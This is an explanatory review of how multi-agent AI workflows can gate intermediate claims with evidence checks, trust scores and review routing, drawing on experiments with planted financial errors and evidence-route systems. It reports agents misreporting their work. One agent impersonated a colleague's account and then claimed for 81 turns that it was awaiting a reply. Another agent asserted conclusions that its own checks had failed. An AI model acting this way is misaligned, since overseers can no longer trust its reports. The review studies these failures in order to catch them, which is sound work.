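# Gating intermediate claims in AI agent workflows: evidence checks, trust scores and routing to review

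## What is a gate on intermediate claims?

A gate on intermediate claims is a check on statements passing from one step of an AI system to the next. Many such systems split a job among several calls to a language model (a program that generates text). Each call uses the output of an earlier one, so a false statement made early can affect every later step. The gate compares a statement with evidence, then forwards it, corrects it, holds it back or sends it to a reviewer.

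*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), which reports an experiment with planted errors, opens with an example of the kind of failure that gates exist to stop. Four AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, write a financial analysis of Boeing. The researcher agent works from the company's filing with the US securities regulator and reports a cost of goods sold (roughly, what it cost to make the things the company sold) of $71.2 billion, but the filing gives $63.1 billion. The analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% on the year. The writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer agent has no access to the filing, so it can only check the text for contradictions. There are none, and it approves the analysis as sound.

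An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%, and the finished text confidently explains a rise that did not happen.

### The workflow as a graph

In an agent workflow, language models and tools carry out a task in steps, and some steps use the output of others. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) represents the workflow as a graph. Each node is a subtask handled by a language model, which may also use tools such as web search, and each edge carries the output of one node to the next. A developer can fix the graph in advance, or a planning model can create it when the task arrives. A handoff is the point where output crosses an edge, and this is where a gate is placed. The Boeing workflow is a very simple graph, with four nodes in a line and three handoffs. Only plain text passes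 between its nodes, without source documents, confidence scores or any note of where a figure came from.

*Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) distinguishes between steps that "derive" and steps that "infer". To derive is to run a deterministic computation over material the workflow already holds, which anyone can replay and get the same answer. To infer is to ask a language model for a judgement in a stated context. A growth rate can be derived, while the supply chain explanation is an inference. Replaying the analyst's calculation would not have caught the error, though, because the error was in the input rather than the arithmetic.

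### One claim through a gate

A gate at the first handoff, between the researcher agent and the analyst agent, first extracts the claims. A claim is a single statement in a step's output that somebody could check by itself. Making it stand alone is the demanding part. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standalone proposition as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is known. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who he is, and "COGS was $71.2B" fails because it leaves out the company and the year. The gate needs something like "Boeing's cost of goods sold in the fiscal year of this filing was $71.2 billion". *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes one way to produce such claims, in which a language model picks out candidate statements and fixed rules then put them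 into a consistent form.

Next, the gate needs evidence, meaning a document, tool result, measurement or computation to check the claim against. It can search for evidence or require the claim to come with it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that requires every proposed claim to include an evidence type and a locator for its source. The system rejects any proposal with a missing or incompatible locator before checking the claim itself. For the Boeing figure, the locator would point to one line of the income statement.

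This step goes much faster if the claim carries its provenance, the record of where it came from and which steps changed it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) describes a framework that keeps a claim's text separate from its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and passes them all along together. The framework is not a gate, because it neither verifies claims nor blocks them. It passes on an unsupported claim with its support status, and someone downstream has to act on that status.

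The verifier is the program, model or person that checks a claim. Singh and Pawar use a plain numeric matcher with no language model. It accepts a number within 2% of the reference, so that rounding $71.2 billion to $71 billion is not flagged as an error. The reported figure is 12.8% above the one in the filing, so the matcher rejects it.

A matcher can't settle whether supply chain disruptions drove up costs, so designers use a language model or a person to check claims like this. Ro and colleagues list the usual model-based verifiers: a model criticises and revises its own answer, several sampled answers go to a majority vote, a separate model judges the answer, or models argue before a judgement is made. Some of these methods add no evidence. Five samples from the same model can agree on a wrong number, and a verifier that has only the text can do little, as the Boeing reviewer shows.

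The gate may also find an attestation, which is a statement, often signed, by an identified party about how a claim was obtained or checked. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format for attestations. Each one names the claim, its type, the party that attests to it and the time. For a measurement, it also gives the value, unit, method, source address and uncertainty. Anyone who holds the source can then rerun the check, which returns verified, rejected or unverifiable. The type matters because different claims need different checks. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) sorts claims in a similar way. Its method compares a direct tool output with the tool's receipt, but for an inference it checks only that the premises exist.

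In the Boeing case, an attestation might show that the researcher agent opened the right filing at a certain time. That would be useful evidence that the agent misread the filing rather than fetching the wrong one, but the $71.2 billion figure would still be wrong. Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a record can be intact and still false.

Many gates then compute a trust score, a number that they compare with a threshold. With the filing in hand and a flat contradiction, a score adds little. It becomes useful when the evidence is partial, say when the filing will not load and a news article gives a similar figure. (Whether claims scored 0.9 really turn out correct nine times in ten is a question of calibration, and a designer has to test it.)

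*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) scores the evidence rather than the claim, using features such as its authority, whether it is current, its signature and any contradictions. The score alone never authorises anything. Fixed rules also require particular types of evidence, so many weak documents cannot replace a required approval. Keeping the score separate from these requirements seems sensible for claims too, so that a newspaper article with a high score cannot replace a required filing.

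Before choosing an outcome, the gate estimates which later claims and actions depend on the claim (its dependents). Quinto and colleagues propose storing a link from each object to its premises. A program can then find the dependents by following those links backwards. In this example, the dependents are the growth rate, the explanation and the reviewer's approval. None of them exists at the first handoff, so the gate has to estimate them from the planned workflow.

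Because the gate has the right number, it corrects the claim and passes on $63.1 billion. If the filing had given $71.2 billion, the gate would have forwarded the claim unchanged. If the filing could not be opened, the gate would have held the claim until somebody found a copy. If Boeing had later restated its accounts and two official figures disagreed, the gate would have sent the claim to a reviewer, because choosing between the figures would require judgement.

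Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tests a similar set of gates on customer-service agents: verification checks the evidence, correction requests a repair, and safe termination stops the episode and hands it to a human. Those gates control changes to a database, where provisional approval is dangerous. Claims can be admitted provisionally with less risk. For example, *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts clinical trial results into tables, admits a value that its verifier could not reproduce, but marks it as uncorroborated and sends it to review.

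Designers also have to decide what happens when a check does not run. The software release gate in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) blocks a release when evidence is missing, a signature fails or a cited log does not match. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied, so a gate that never ran can look the same as one that found no problems. The evidence check therefore has to report a failure to block the release.

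Last, the gate records what it did. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* keeps every proposed claim with its evidence type, locator and verification status. Under Im's stricter rule, a gate counts as having run only if its log entry points to a specific session, tool call, stored artifact or checkpoint.

### True, supported, correctly attributed

The gate in the Boeing example compared a claim with a filing without establishing what Boeing spent. The difference is usually harmless, but people can confuse three properties here, and a claim can have any one without the other two. A claim is *true* if it matches the world, *supported* if the available evidence backs it, and *correctly attributed* if the source it cites backs it. The cases below vary the example so that only one property holds in each. Suppose that the true cost is $63.1 billion and that a data vendor's page wrongly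 lists $71.2 billion.

| The agent's claim and citation | Evidence at the gate | True | Supported | Correctly attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $63.1 billion, citing a press release that gives only revenue | The press release | Yes | No | No |
| $71.2 billion, citing the filing | The vendor's page | No | Yes | No |
| $71.2 billion, citing the vendor's page | The filing | No | No | Yes |

Rashkin and colleagues offer a test for the last two properties. Given a source P and a statement s, would a reader affirm "According to P, s"? The test concerns attribution if P is the source that the claim cites, and support if P is whatever the gate holds. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test and leave the quality of the source to another measure. A gate has the same limit, so if its evidence is the vendor's page, it will pass the $71.2 billion figure even if the figure is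 wrong.

AI-generated citations often fail to support the claims they accompany. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models that write research reports with citations. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked. The linked pages supported between 24% and 77% of the cited facts, depending on the model. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 biomedical citations whose identifiers led to a real paper. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% partly supported it, and the rest did not support it. The study found no detectable association between these unsupportive citations and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded.

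A gate that only confirms that a source exists doesn't check whether the source supports the claim. A bad citation is a good reason to look for better evidence, but it does little to show that the claim is false, so a gate that rejects every badly cited claim will reject some true ones.

### What "propagation-aware" adds

Unlike a fact-checker who receives the finished report, a propagation-aware gate checks each intermediate claim before the report is finished and gives more weight to the later claims that depend on it.

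Timing matters because a claim can become harder to check with each handoff. At the first handoff, the verifier needs only one number and one line of the filing. At the second, the claim is that costs rose 8.3%, and checking it takes two years' figures and a calculation. At the third, the claim is that supply chain disruptions pushed costs up, and the filing may have no line to compare it with. Singh and Pawar argue that these transformations destroy the information a late check would need.

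The paper's own example is less severe, because the writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion figure and a late verifier with the filing could catch it. An early correction changes only that number. By the time of a late check, the growth rate and the explanation are wrong too, and no agent remains to find and redo them.

Dependents matter because two claims that are equally likely to be wrong can carry different risks. Suppose the researcher agent reports the cost figure and the city of Boeing's headquarters, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. No other claim depends on the city, but three depend on the cost figure. If an error in the cost figure spoils all three, the expected number of bad items, counting the figure itself, is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, against 0.1 for the city. An ordinary fact check would treat the two claims alike, while a propagation-aware gate might forward the city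 and require a second source for the cost figure.

However, an error does not always spoil everything downstream. Ro and colleagues introduced faults into more than 100 workflow graphs and measured how much the final result changed. Faults in the middle of a workflow did the least damage, because later steps could often correct them. They also found little or no correlation between the number of steps a node feeds directly and the damage its errors did. They counted steps rather than single claims, and only immediate successors, but the finding is still a reason not to rely on simply counting dependents. A gate needs an estimate of how much the final output would change if the claim were false, which is harder to produce than a count.

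"Propagation-aware gating" is best read as describing a family of designs, which their developers publish under several names. Singh and Pawar use the term "boundary gates", Ro and colleagues use "selective verification", and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use "evidence gating". *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) has "propagation-aware" in its full title, but applies the term to measuring uncertainty. The designs differ in what they check, and few cover the whole idea. Boundary gates check at the right time, but they treat a figure that the whole analysis depends on like any other number. Selective verification assesses how much influence each step has, then checks the step's output as a whole. VeriWeave Govern decides whether to allow proposed actions, such as deploying software or releasing data, and considers claims only as evidence for those actions.

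## What happens to a false claim as agents pass it on, and does early checking stop it?

As agents rewrite one another's text, some false claims disappear, some stay the same, and some turn into new claims that are harder to check. In the main experiment on the subject, gates at every handoff removed most of the false claims, while a check at the end removed almost none. But the gates probably used an answer key, and the end check could not correct anything, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from checking early.

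In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) found that a single model's early mistake can lead it to make further false claims that it would not otherwise make. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B-chat could identify 67%, 87% and 94% of the incorrect claims as wrong, respectively. In a workflow, the next agent may have less information for judging a claim, because it may never see the source.

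### 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar used the four agents of the Boeing example (researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer) and questions from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings with expert-annotated answers. Of these questions, 140 had numbers to falsify. A script changed two or three numbers per question in the researcher's output, 346 in all, before the analyst received it. The script moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. The 12.8% Boeing error is smaller than any dollar error in the test.

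Two detectors then checked every agent's output for each error. One was gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was instructed to flag suspicious figures as an auditor would but had no source to check them against. The other was a numeric matcher that compared the figures with reference values.

| Output checked | gpt-4o judge | Matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
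| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

For both detectors, detection drops most at the first handoff, where the analyst turns figures into growth rates and ratios. The reviewer's edit has little effect on detection. Singh and Pawar count 82 of the errors (23.7%) as having survived undetected because neither detector finds them in the final text.

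That is probably too pessimistic. The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, which would include any that an agent left out. In a later experiment without checks, 34% of the planted figures were missing from the writer's text. The table would not distinguish errors the writer dropped from errors it disguised. Different models wrote the text in the two experiments, so one set of figures can't be subtracted from the other.

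The loss is not always permanent either. Both detectors missed about 30 errors at one stage that were detected again at a later one, which seems to conflict with Singh and Pawar's description of the transformation as irreversible.

Better models find more of the errors, but still miss some. Given the researcher's output, where the errors are easiest to see, five models found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5) of them. Wrong percentages were easier to spot than wrong dollar amounts, since a cost figure can be well off and still look reasonable for a large company. Singh and Pawar estimate that the best model would find only 60–65% of the errors in the final text, but they extrapolated this from the measured rates of decline and did not test it. They also don't report how many correct figures the models flagged, and a model can reach a high detection rate by flagging everything.

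### A gate at every handoff

The next experiment compared no check, a check after the reviewer only, and the same kind of check at all three handoffs. All the agents ran on gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model. When a check found a wrong figure, it added a correction to the text, with an instruction for the next agent to use it.

| Result | No check | End check | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
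| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

About 202 errors survived with the end check and 56 with the gates, a difference far too large to be chance. The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds.

The gates caught 266 errors, but in 87 of those cases (32.7%) the wrong figure was removed and the next agent didn't supply the right one, leaving a gap in the analysis. Singh and Pawar attribute the fall in rated quality from 4.44 to 3.93 to these gaps. They expect most of the loss to disappear if the gate puts the correct value directly into the next agent's input, but they have not tested this.

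The size of the quality loss is uncertain. Gated reports scored 0.51 points lower than reports checked only at the end, but 0.23 points lower than reports with no check. The end check doesn't change the report, so the 0.28-point difference between those two comparison groups can only come from variation between runs or ratings, and it is more than half the size of the 0.51-point drop. The rater also scored internal consistency without access to the true figures, so a coherent report about a false number could score higher than an accurate report with missing information.

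The 0.4% false-positive rate is one mistaken intervention out of 266. But 266 is also the number of planted errors the gates caught, so the calculation seems to leave out the correct figures the gates examined and could have flagged. A designer needs to know what share of correct claims a gate stops. In a workflow with 1,000 correct figures and 10 wrong ones, a gate that stopped 2% of the correct figures would raise 20 false alarms, twice the number of real errors.

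### How much of the benefit is timing?

Singh and Pawar's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The end check could flag an error but could neither correct the report nor send it back, so errors were bound to survive at about the same rate as with no check. The 2.3-point difference between the two rates amounts to eight errors and is best read as noise.

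A fairer comparison, which Singh and Pawar didn't run, would let the end check return the report for repair. In the first experiment, the matcher still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so a late check with the same references could have caught many errors. It would also have to rerun the other three agents, so early gates might well need less computation even if both arrangements produced equally accurate reports.

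The gates also had unusually good evidence. In the first experiment, the matcher's references were FinanceBench's answers, the passages that support them, and the researcher's output before the script changed it. Singh and Pawar don't list the references for the later gates, but they describe the same kind of matcher checking against reference values. A real workflow has no answer key or error-free copy of its own text. It may have the filing, but the gate still has to find the right line in it. The 16.2% therefore applies to gates that already have the right evidence, which is often the hardest part to get.

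Planting every error in the researcher's output also favours the first gate, because that gate comes before the analyst and can't catch any arithmetic mistakes the analyst makes.

### Do the escape probabilities multiply?

Singh and Pawar describe the spread of an error as a Markov process, in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. At each handoff it gets past the gate with an escape probability equal to one minus the gate's detection rate. To survive, it has to get past all three gates, so the model multiplies the probabilities:

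P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The measured figure is 0.162. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to errors that the matcher missed because values had been rounded or had changed format or unit.

A more basic problem is the denominator. The gates after the researcher, the analyst and the writer flagged 261, 179 and 37 errors respectively, and Singh and Pawar divide each count by all 346 errors. For the last gate, this gives a detection rate of 10.7% and an escape probability of 89.3%, which they use to argue that errors in finished narrative are nearly impossible to recover. But only 24.6% of the errors, about 85, were still in the text when that gate ran, so most of the errors counted as escapes were already gone. If the 37 flagged errors were among those 85, the gate caught about 43% of the remaining errors, and the escape rate was about 57%.

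Correcting the denominators makes the model fit worse. The escape rates for errors still in the text are then about 22%, 26% and 57%, and their product is about 3%, much further from the measured 16.2%.

The multiplication fails because the gates mostly catch the same errors. All three together caught 266, only five more than the first gate alone. The first gate missed 85 errors (by coincidence the same number as above), and the later gates caught five of them. The other 80, or 94%, got past all three gates, whereas the model predicted only 43% (0.483 × 0.893). This is unsurprising, since all three gates use the same matching method. If the matcher can't tell that "71200" in a table of millions means $71.2 billion, it will probably fail at the next handoff too.

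Those 80 errors are 23.1% of the total, more than twice the 10.6% the model predicted. Fewer than 23.1% of the errors survived, presumably because agents dropped some of the uncaught ones unprompted, as they did when there were no gates.

So a designer should not multiply the miss rates of similar gates to predict how a longer workflow will behave. Singh and Pawar multiply them for a six-agent workflow and predict that about 8–12% of false claims will survive. A second gate adds protection if it can catch what the first one misses, for example by using different evidence or a different method.

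The counts are also relevant to the advice to prioritize the first gate. Nearly all the errors that were caught were caught there first, but 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the analyst's output afterwards, compared with 92.2% without gates. At least 174 of the 179 errors flagged at the second gate had already been flagged at the first. The analyst may have ignored the corrections, or it may have repeated the wrong figures while explaining that they were wrong, and the matcher counted the repetitions.

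*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents plan a trip with errors planted in their instructions. The original scoring counted an agent's report of a teammate's error as the agent's own error.

The planted figures fell most sharply after the second gate, from 70.2% to 24.6%. Singh and Pawar never ran the first gate alone, so its separate effect on the final report is unknown.

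### Errors that fade

*Hallucination Cascade* reports that errors mostly shrink. In each of 500 runs on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, two or three models answered a question in turn, each seeing all the earlier answers. Each claim in an answer received a score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), based on its similarity to reference facts and a language model's judgement. These scores combine into a score *h* for the whole answer.

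The study measures the change in score in three ways. Relative propagation is the proportional change from one agent to the next, (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) / hᵢ₋₁. Cumulative deviation is the last score minus the first. The amplification factor is the last score divided by the first, so a value below 1 means the score fell. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a cumulative deviation of −0.150 and an amplification factor of about 0.64. In two-agent chains, the factor was 0.84.

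The study also matches individual claims from one agent's answer to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of these claims, weakened 19.4%, left the error in 21.3% and made 7.3% worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% had been right until an agent distorted or removed them.

These results have a serious confound because the main runs seem to have used the same model order every time, with GPT-5.3 first and LLaMA-3-70B last. LLaMA's average score, 0.272413, is identical to the average for the last agent in three-agent chains, and GPT-5.3's average is identical to that of the first agents. Some of the improvement may therefore come from LLaMA writing answers that score better.

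A separate comparison of six model orders helps distinguish the two effects. Chains ending in LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending in GPT-5.3 at 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of last model clearly matters. But GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, which means the same model did better when it could see other agents' answers. Errors do seem to fade, but on that comparison the drop is about 0.09 rather than the headline 0.15.

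Factual accuracy in three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even though the hallucination score improved. Deleted and overcorrected claims explain at least part of the drop, because an agent can lower its hallucination score by removing doubtful statements, some of which are true. The study also describes plans to test planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but gives no results for them.

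The contrast with the financial workflow is smaller than it looks, because agents in both studies lose many false claims on their own but do not correct them reliably. An agent with the question, every earlier draft and some general knowledge of photosynthesis is better placed to correct a mistake than an analyst who has only the researcher's text on a company's costs. Even so, about 39% of the planted figures were gone from the unchecked financial reports.

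Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, treat growth and fading as something to measure for each agent. They run the same task with and without an introduced error and record how much each agent's input and output change. From these pairs they estimate a response matrix M for each agent:

change in output ≈ M × change in input

The matrix covers several kinds of error, so it can also represent one kind leading to another. Effects multiply along a path and add up where paths meet. For a single kind of error, suppose an analyst passes on 0.8 of a change and a writer passes on 0.5. The final text then receives 0.4 of it. If the writer also reads the researcher's text directly, that path adds 0.5, for a total of 0.9.

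Across six workflow designs, the method's predicted ranking of how strongly each condition responds to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would mean identical order. The average for direct regression was 0.47. The method predicts how much the content changes, not the chance of a wrong answer. It is still a better starting point than a single escape rate per handoff, because it accounts for branches and for agents that repair what they receive.

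### Where errors begin in ordinary runs

We know where a planted error starts, but in ordinary runs someone has to read the record to find where an error began. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 runs from seven agent systems, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong answer. Human annotators marked the responsible step in each of those 443 runs, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. For example, if step 2 misreads a table, step 4 calculates from the misreading, and correcting step 2 would fix the answer, then step 2 is responsible. The annotators picked the same step 77.9% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

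Models did much worse. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the 13 models, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the runs with a wrong answer. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on mistakes in using tools. The remaining runs were hard cases because Liu and colleagues had removed every run on which four model judges fully agreed.

Liu and colleagues had three models check a run either all at once or one step at a time, stopping when the model reported an error. Checking step by step raised the average accuracy in locating the error from 24.3% to 36.6%, but used nearly three times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It made little difference to whether a model detected that a run had gone wrong. For GPT-5, a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms fell slightly, from 70.2 to 68.5. Early checking therefore seems to help more with locating an error than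 with detecting one. Locating the error helps with repair, because the workflow can keep everything before the point where the error began.

This benchmark only weakly supports the claim that early errors dominate later failures, though Singh and Pawar cite it as confirmation. Its definition selects the earliest decisive step, and its main results measure how well models can find that step rather than how early it comes.

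In 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) found that the fault behind the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. These numbers also depend on a rule that selects the earliest fault, and a language model (Claude) annotated each run, reading it once. In 37 of the 88 runs that had human labels, Claude placed the origin before the step that people had marked as decisive.

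A sample of failed runs also can't show how often an early error does no harm, because it leaves out the runs that recovered. Ro and colleagues found in their fault tests that the final steps were the most vulnerable. Both results can be true, since errors may start early more often but do more damage when they start late.

The same 95 runs contain stronger evidence for a separate gate. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) finds similar behaviour at a single handoff. The receiving agent had enough evidence to correct the message but moved towards the specific wrong answer the earlier agent had given. A workflow that passes evidence along with a claim therefore also needs something to compare the two, and the agent about to use the claim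 may be a poor choice.

Wang and colleagues judged afterward that independent checks of the unused evidence would have caught most of the failures, but they did not rerun the workflows with such checks.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The planted errors in the financial reports are easy to study because each has one correct value and differs from it by a clear margin. Natural errors can be harder to catch. Suppose the researcher agent copies last year's cost from the next column of the income statement. The number is in the filing, so a matcher that looks for it anywhere in the right passage will accept it unless the gate also checks the year. Singh and Pawar didn't test shifts below 5%, and their gates would accept shifts within their 2% tolerance.

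Many natural errors aren't numerical. Most of the faults that Wang and colleagues recorded were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A gate could have caught the false claim that Alex had received the question by checking the chat log, which showed who had received the message.

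## How can a gate check a claim against evidence?

A gate can match numbers, test whether a passage implies the claim, open the cited source, rerun a calculation or ask a language model to judge. Each method misses errors that another would catch, so some recent designs fix in advance which kinds of evidence a claim needs. One such design, PRIME, blocked every conclusion that lacked the required evidence in the design's main test. Such a gate will still pass a false claim if the source is wrong or the requirements are incomplete.

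### Splitting text into claims

*FActScore*, a well-known method published by Min, Krishna and colleagues in 2023, grades biographies written by language models. A model splits each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and a checker looks for support for each fact in Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts with support, so a biography with 30 supported facts out of 40 scores 75%. The separate verdicts are more useful to a gate than the score, because later steps may depend on one of the ten unsupported facts.

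Suppose the writer agent in the Boeing example produces the sentence "Cost of goods sold rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions." It contains three claims: the cost was $71.2 billion, it rose 8.3% from the previous year, and the disruptions caused the rise. Each needs a different check. A poor splitter might replace the third claim with "Boeing had supply chain disruptions", which is easy to confirm, and the gate would never check whether the disruptions caused the rise.

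### Comparing a claim with its evidence

The simplest check compares two numbers. For a true cost of $63.1 billion, the 2% tolerance that Singh and Pawar use in their gates accepts anything from about $61.8 billion to $64.4 billion. (Their matcher for counting surviving errors used a stricter 1%.) A tolerance that suits rounding can be too loose for later arithmetic. Suppose Boeing's revenue was $66 billion and its cost was $63.1 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2.9 billion. A claimed cost of $64.3 billion would pass the check, but the profit calculated from it would be $1.7 billion, about 41% too low. A gate should therefore use a tighter tolerance when a later step will subtract the number from another of similar size.

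An entailment check tests whether a passage of text, if true, means a claim must also be true. A model trained for this usually answers "entailed", "contradicted" or "neither". The line of the income statement that gives $63.1 billion contradicts the $71.2 billion claim. The supply chain claim is harder to check. If the filing mentions late deliveries in one paragraph and costs in another, it doesn't entail that the late deliveries raised costs. The right answer is then "neither", and the gate should look for more evidence rather than treat the claim as false. The result also depends on which passage the gate selects. A table row, for example, needs the column heading that gives the year and the note that amounts are in millions.

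A gate can catch invented references, dead links and misquotations by reopening the cited source. In the Boeing case, the researcher agent cited a real filing but misread it, so reopening the source would help only if the gate also read the cost line.

Rerunning a calculation catches arithmetic errors but not a wrong input like the analyst's, so the gate should check the figures before running the formula on them.

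Rerunning works best when the claim is about what a program does. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate warnings from tools that look for bugs without running the code. To confirm a bug, the agent submits an input that should trigger it. The harness, the fixed code around the model, runs the input and checks whether the fault occurs at the flagged line. In a test on 142 faulty pieces of code and their 142 repaired versions, the system confirmed every real bug and reported none in the repaired code. The agent tried to confirm a bug in 138 of the repaired versions, and the harness rejected every attempt.

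That check can confirm a fault but can't rule one out, because another input might still trigger it. The crash check alone would also have accepted two fake crash reports that He and colleagues wrote, although no agent produced one in the tests.

For a claim like the supply chain explanation, the gate may have to ask a model to judge. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measured how often such judgements are wrong. In 240 tasks about clinical trials and software security, it replaced some database lookups with passages that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, had to read. Of the 298 judgements that entered the record, 10.1% were wrong. When a second judgement had to agree with the first, 222 entered the record and 2.7% of them were wrong.

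Wrong judgements fell from about 30 to six, and correct ones from about 268 to 216. The improvement is still larger than one might expect from one model, given that Singh and Pawar's three similar gates mostly missed the same errors. Asking a model twice appears to filter out some of its less stable mistakes, but it won't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

Models also approve too easily. He et al. asked GLM-5 whether 128 code changes would pass their tests, without letting it run the tests. The reported scores imply that GLM-5 caught only about 10 of the 64 bad changes and wrongly rejected four of the 64 good ones.

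### Requiring the right kinds of evidence

Suppose a gate gives a claim 0.3 points for each news article that supports it and 0.6 for the company's filing, and forwards the claim if it scores at least 0.8. Three articles that copied the same wrong number would give the claim 0.9 points, so the gate would forward it although nobody had opened the filing. VeriWeave Govern avoids this for proposed actions by requiring some types of evidence. PRIME applies a similar idea to conclusions.

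PRIME starts with a list of yes-or-no conditions and a set of *evidence routes*. A route is a combination of conditions that together justify a conclusion. Khosravi and Huo give the example of a company that accepts a software security report for investigation in either of two cases:

- Route 1: the report has a description, a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed.
- Route 2: the report has a description and a reference to a published advisory, with a working address field.

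A ledger records each condition as unknown, true or false. Every condition starts as unknown, and only a check can change it. Here is how the ledger might develop:

| Condition | After two checks | After the curator check | After the advisory checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | True | True | True |
| Severity rating | True | True | True |
| Curator review | Unknown | False | False |
| Published advisory | Unknown | Unknown | True |
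| Address of advisory | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| May the agent accept the report? | No | No | Yes, by route 2 |

The failed curator check closes route 1 for good, but route 2 is still open because its last two conditions are unknown rather than false. A gate that treated "not checked" as "failed" would have given up too early. (The full version of PRIME has a fourth value for conditions on which observations conflict.)

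Conclusions also have an order of strength. "The report has a description" is weaker than "the report is ready for investigation". The gate authorizes a conclusion when the ledger completes a route to it or to a stronger one. In symbols, with *z* for the ledger and *P*(*d*) for the routes to conclusion *d*:

*c* is authorized ⇔ for some *d* at least as strong as *c*, *z* establishes every condition on some route in *P*(*d*)

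PRIME fixes the routes before any check runs, so neither the agent nor the designer can relax a requirement after seeing it fail.

A gate could accept a claim about a company's cost of goods if a filing for the right company and year has a cost line that matches the claim. If the filing won't load, the gate could instead require the company's results announcement and the regulator's own data to agree.

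Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards the strongest conclusion that the records support. The highest possible average is 59.2.

| Setup | Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the routes and its ledger, no gate | 26.7% | 38.0 |
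| Gate only | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate, plus hints about what to check next | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate and hints, plus automatic completion of open checks | 0% | 59.2 |

Telling an agent the rules did not make it follow them. The agent without a gate reported 67 conclusions even though its own ledger recorded a failed check on every route to them. An agent that saw only the request and the tools made fewer unsupported claims (13.0%), largely because it reached a conclusion less often.

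The zeros were guaranteed, because the benchmark scored conclusions by the same routes that PRIME enforced and fixed code read the records without error. Khosravi and Huo also adapted three earlier gating systems to the same tasks, and those produced zeros too. The score column is more informative. A gate by itself made the agent less useful, because the agent settled for the first conclusion the gate allowed. The hints recovered that loss, and automatic completion accounted for the remaining gain.

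Completion did so well partly because the tasks gave the exact location of each record. A simple script with no language model, which ran the remaining checks in random order, also reached 59.2 when allowed twice the minimum number of tool calls. In a version where each condition had three possible locations, the agent scored 51.5 on the tightest budget, compared with 40.3 for a script that tried the locations in order. With twice that budget, the script did better, 58.5 to 48.8, because the agent stopped early.

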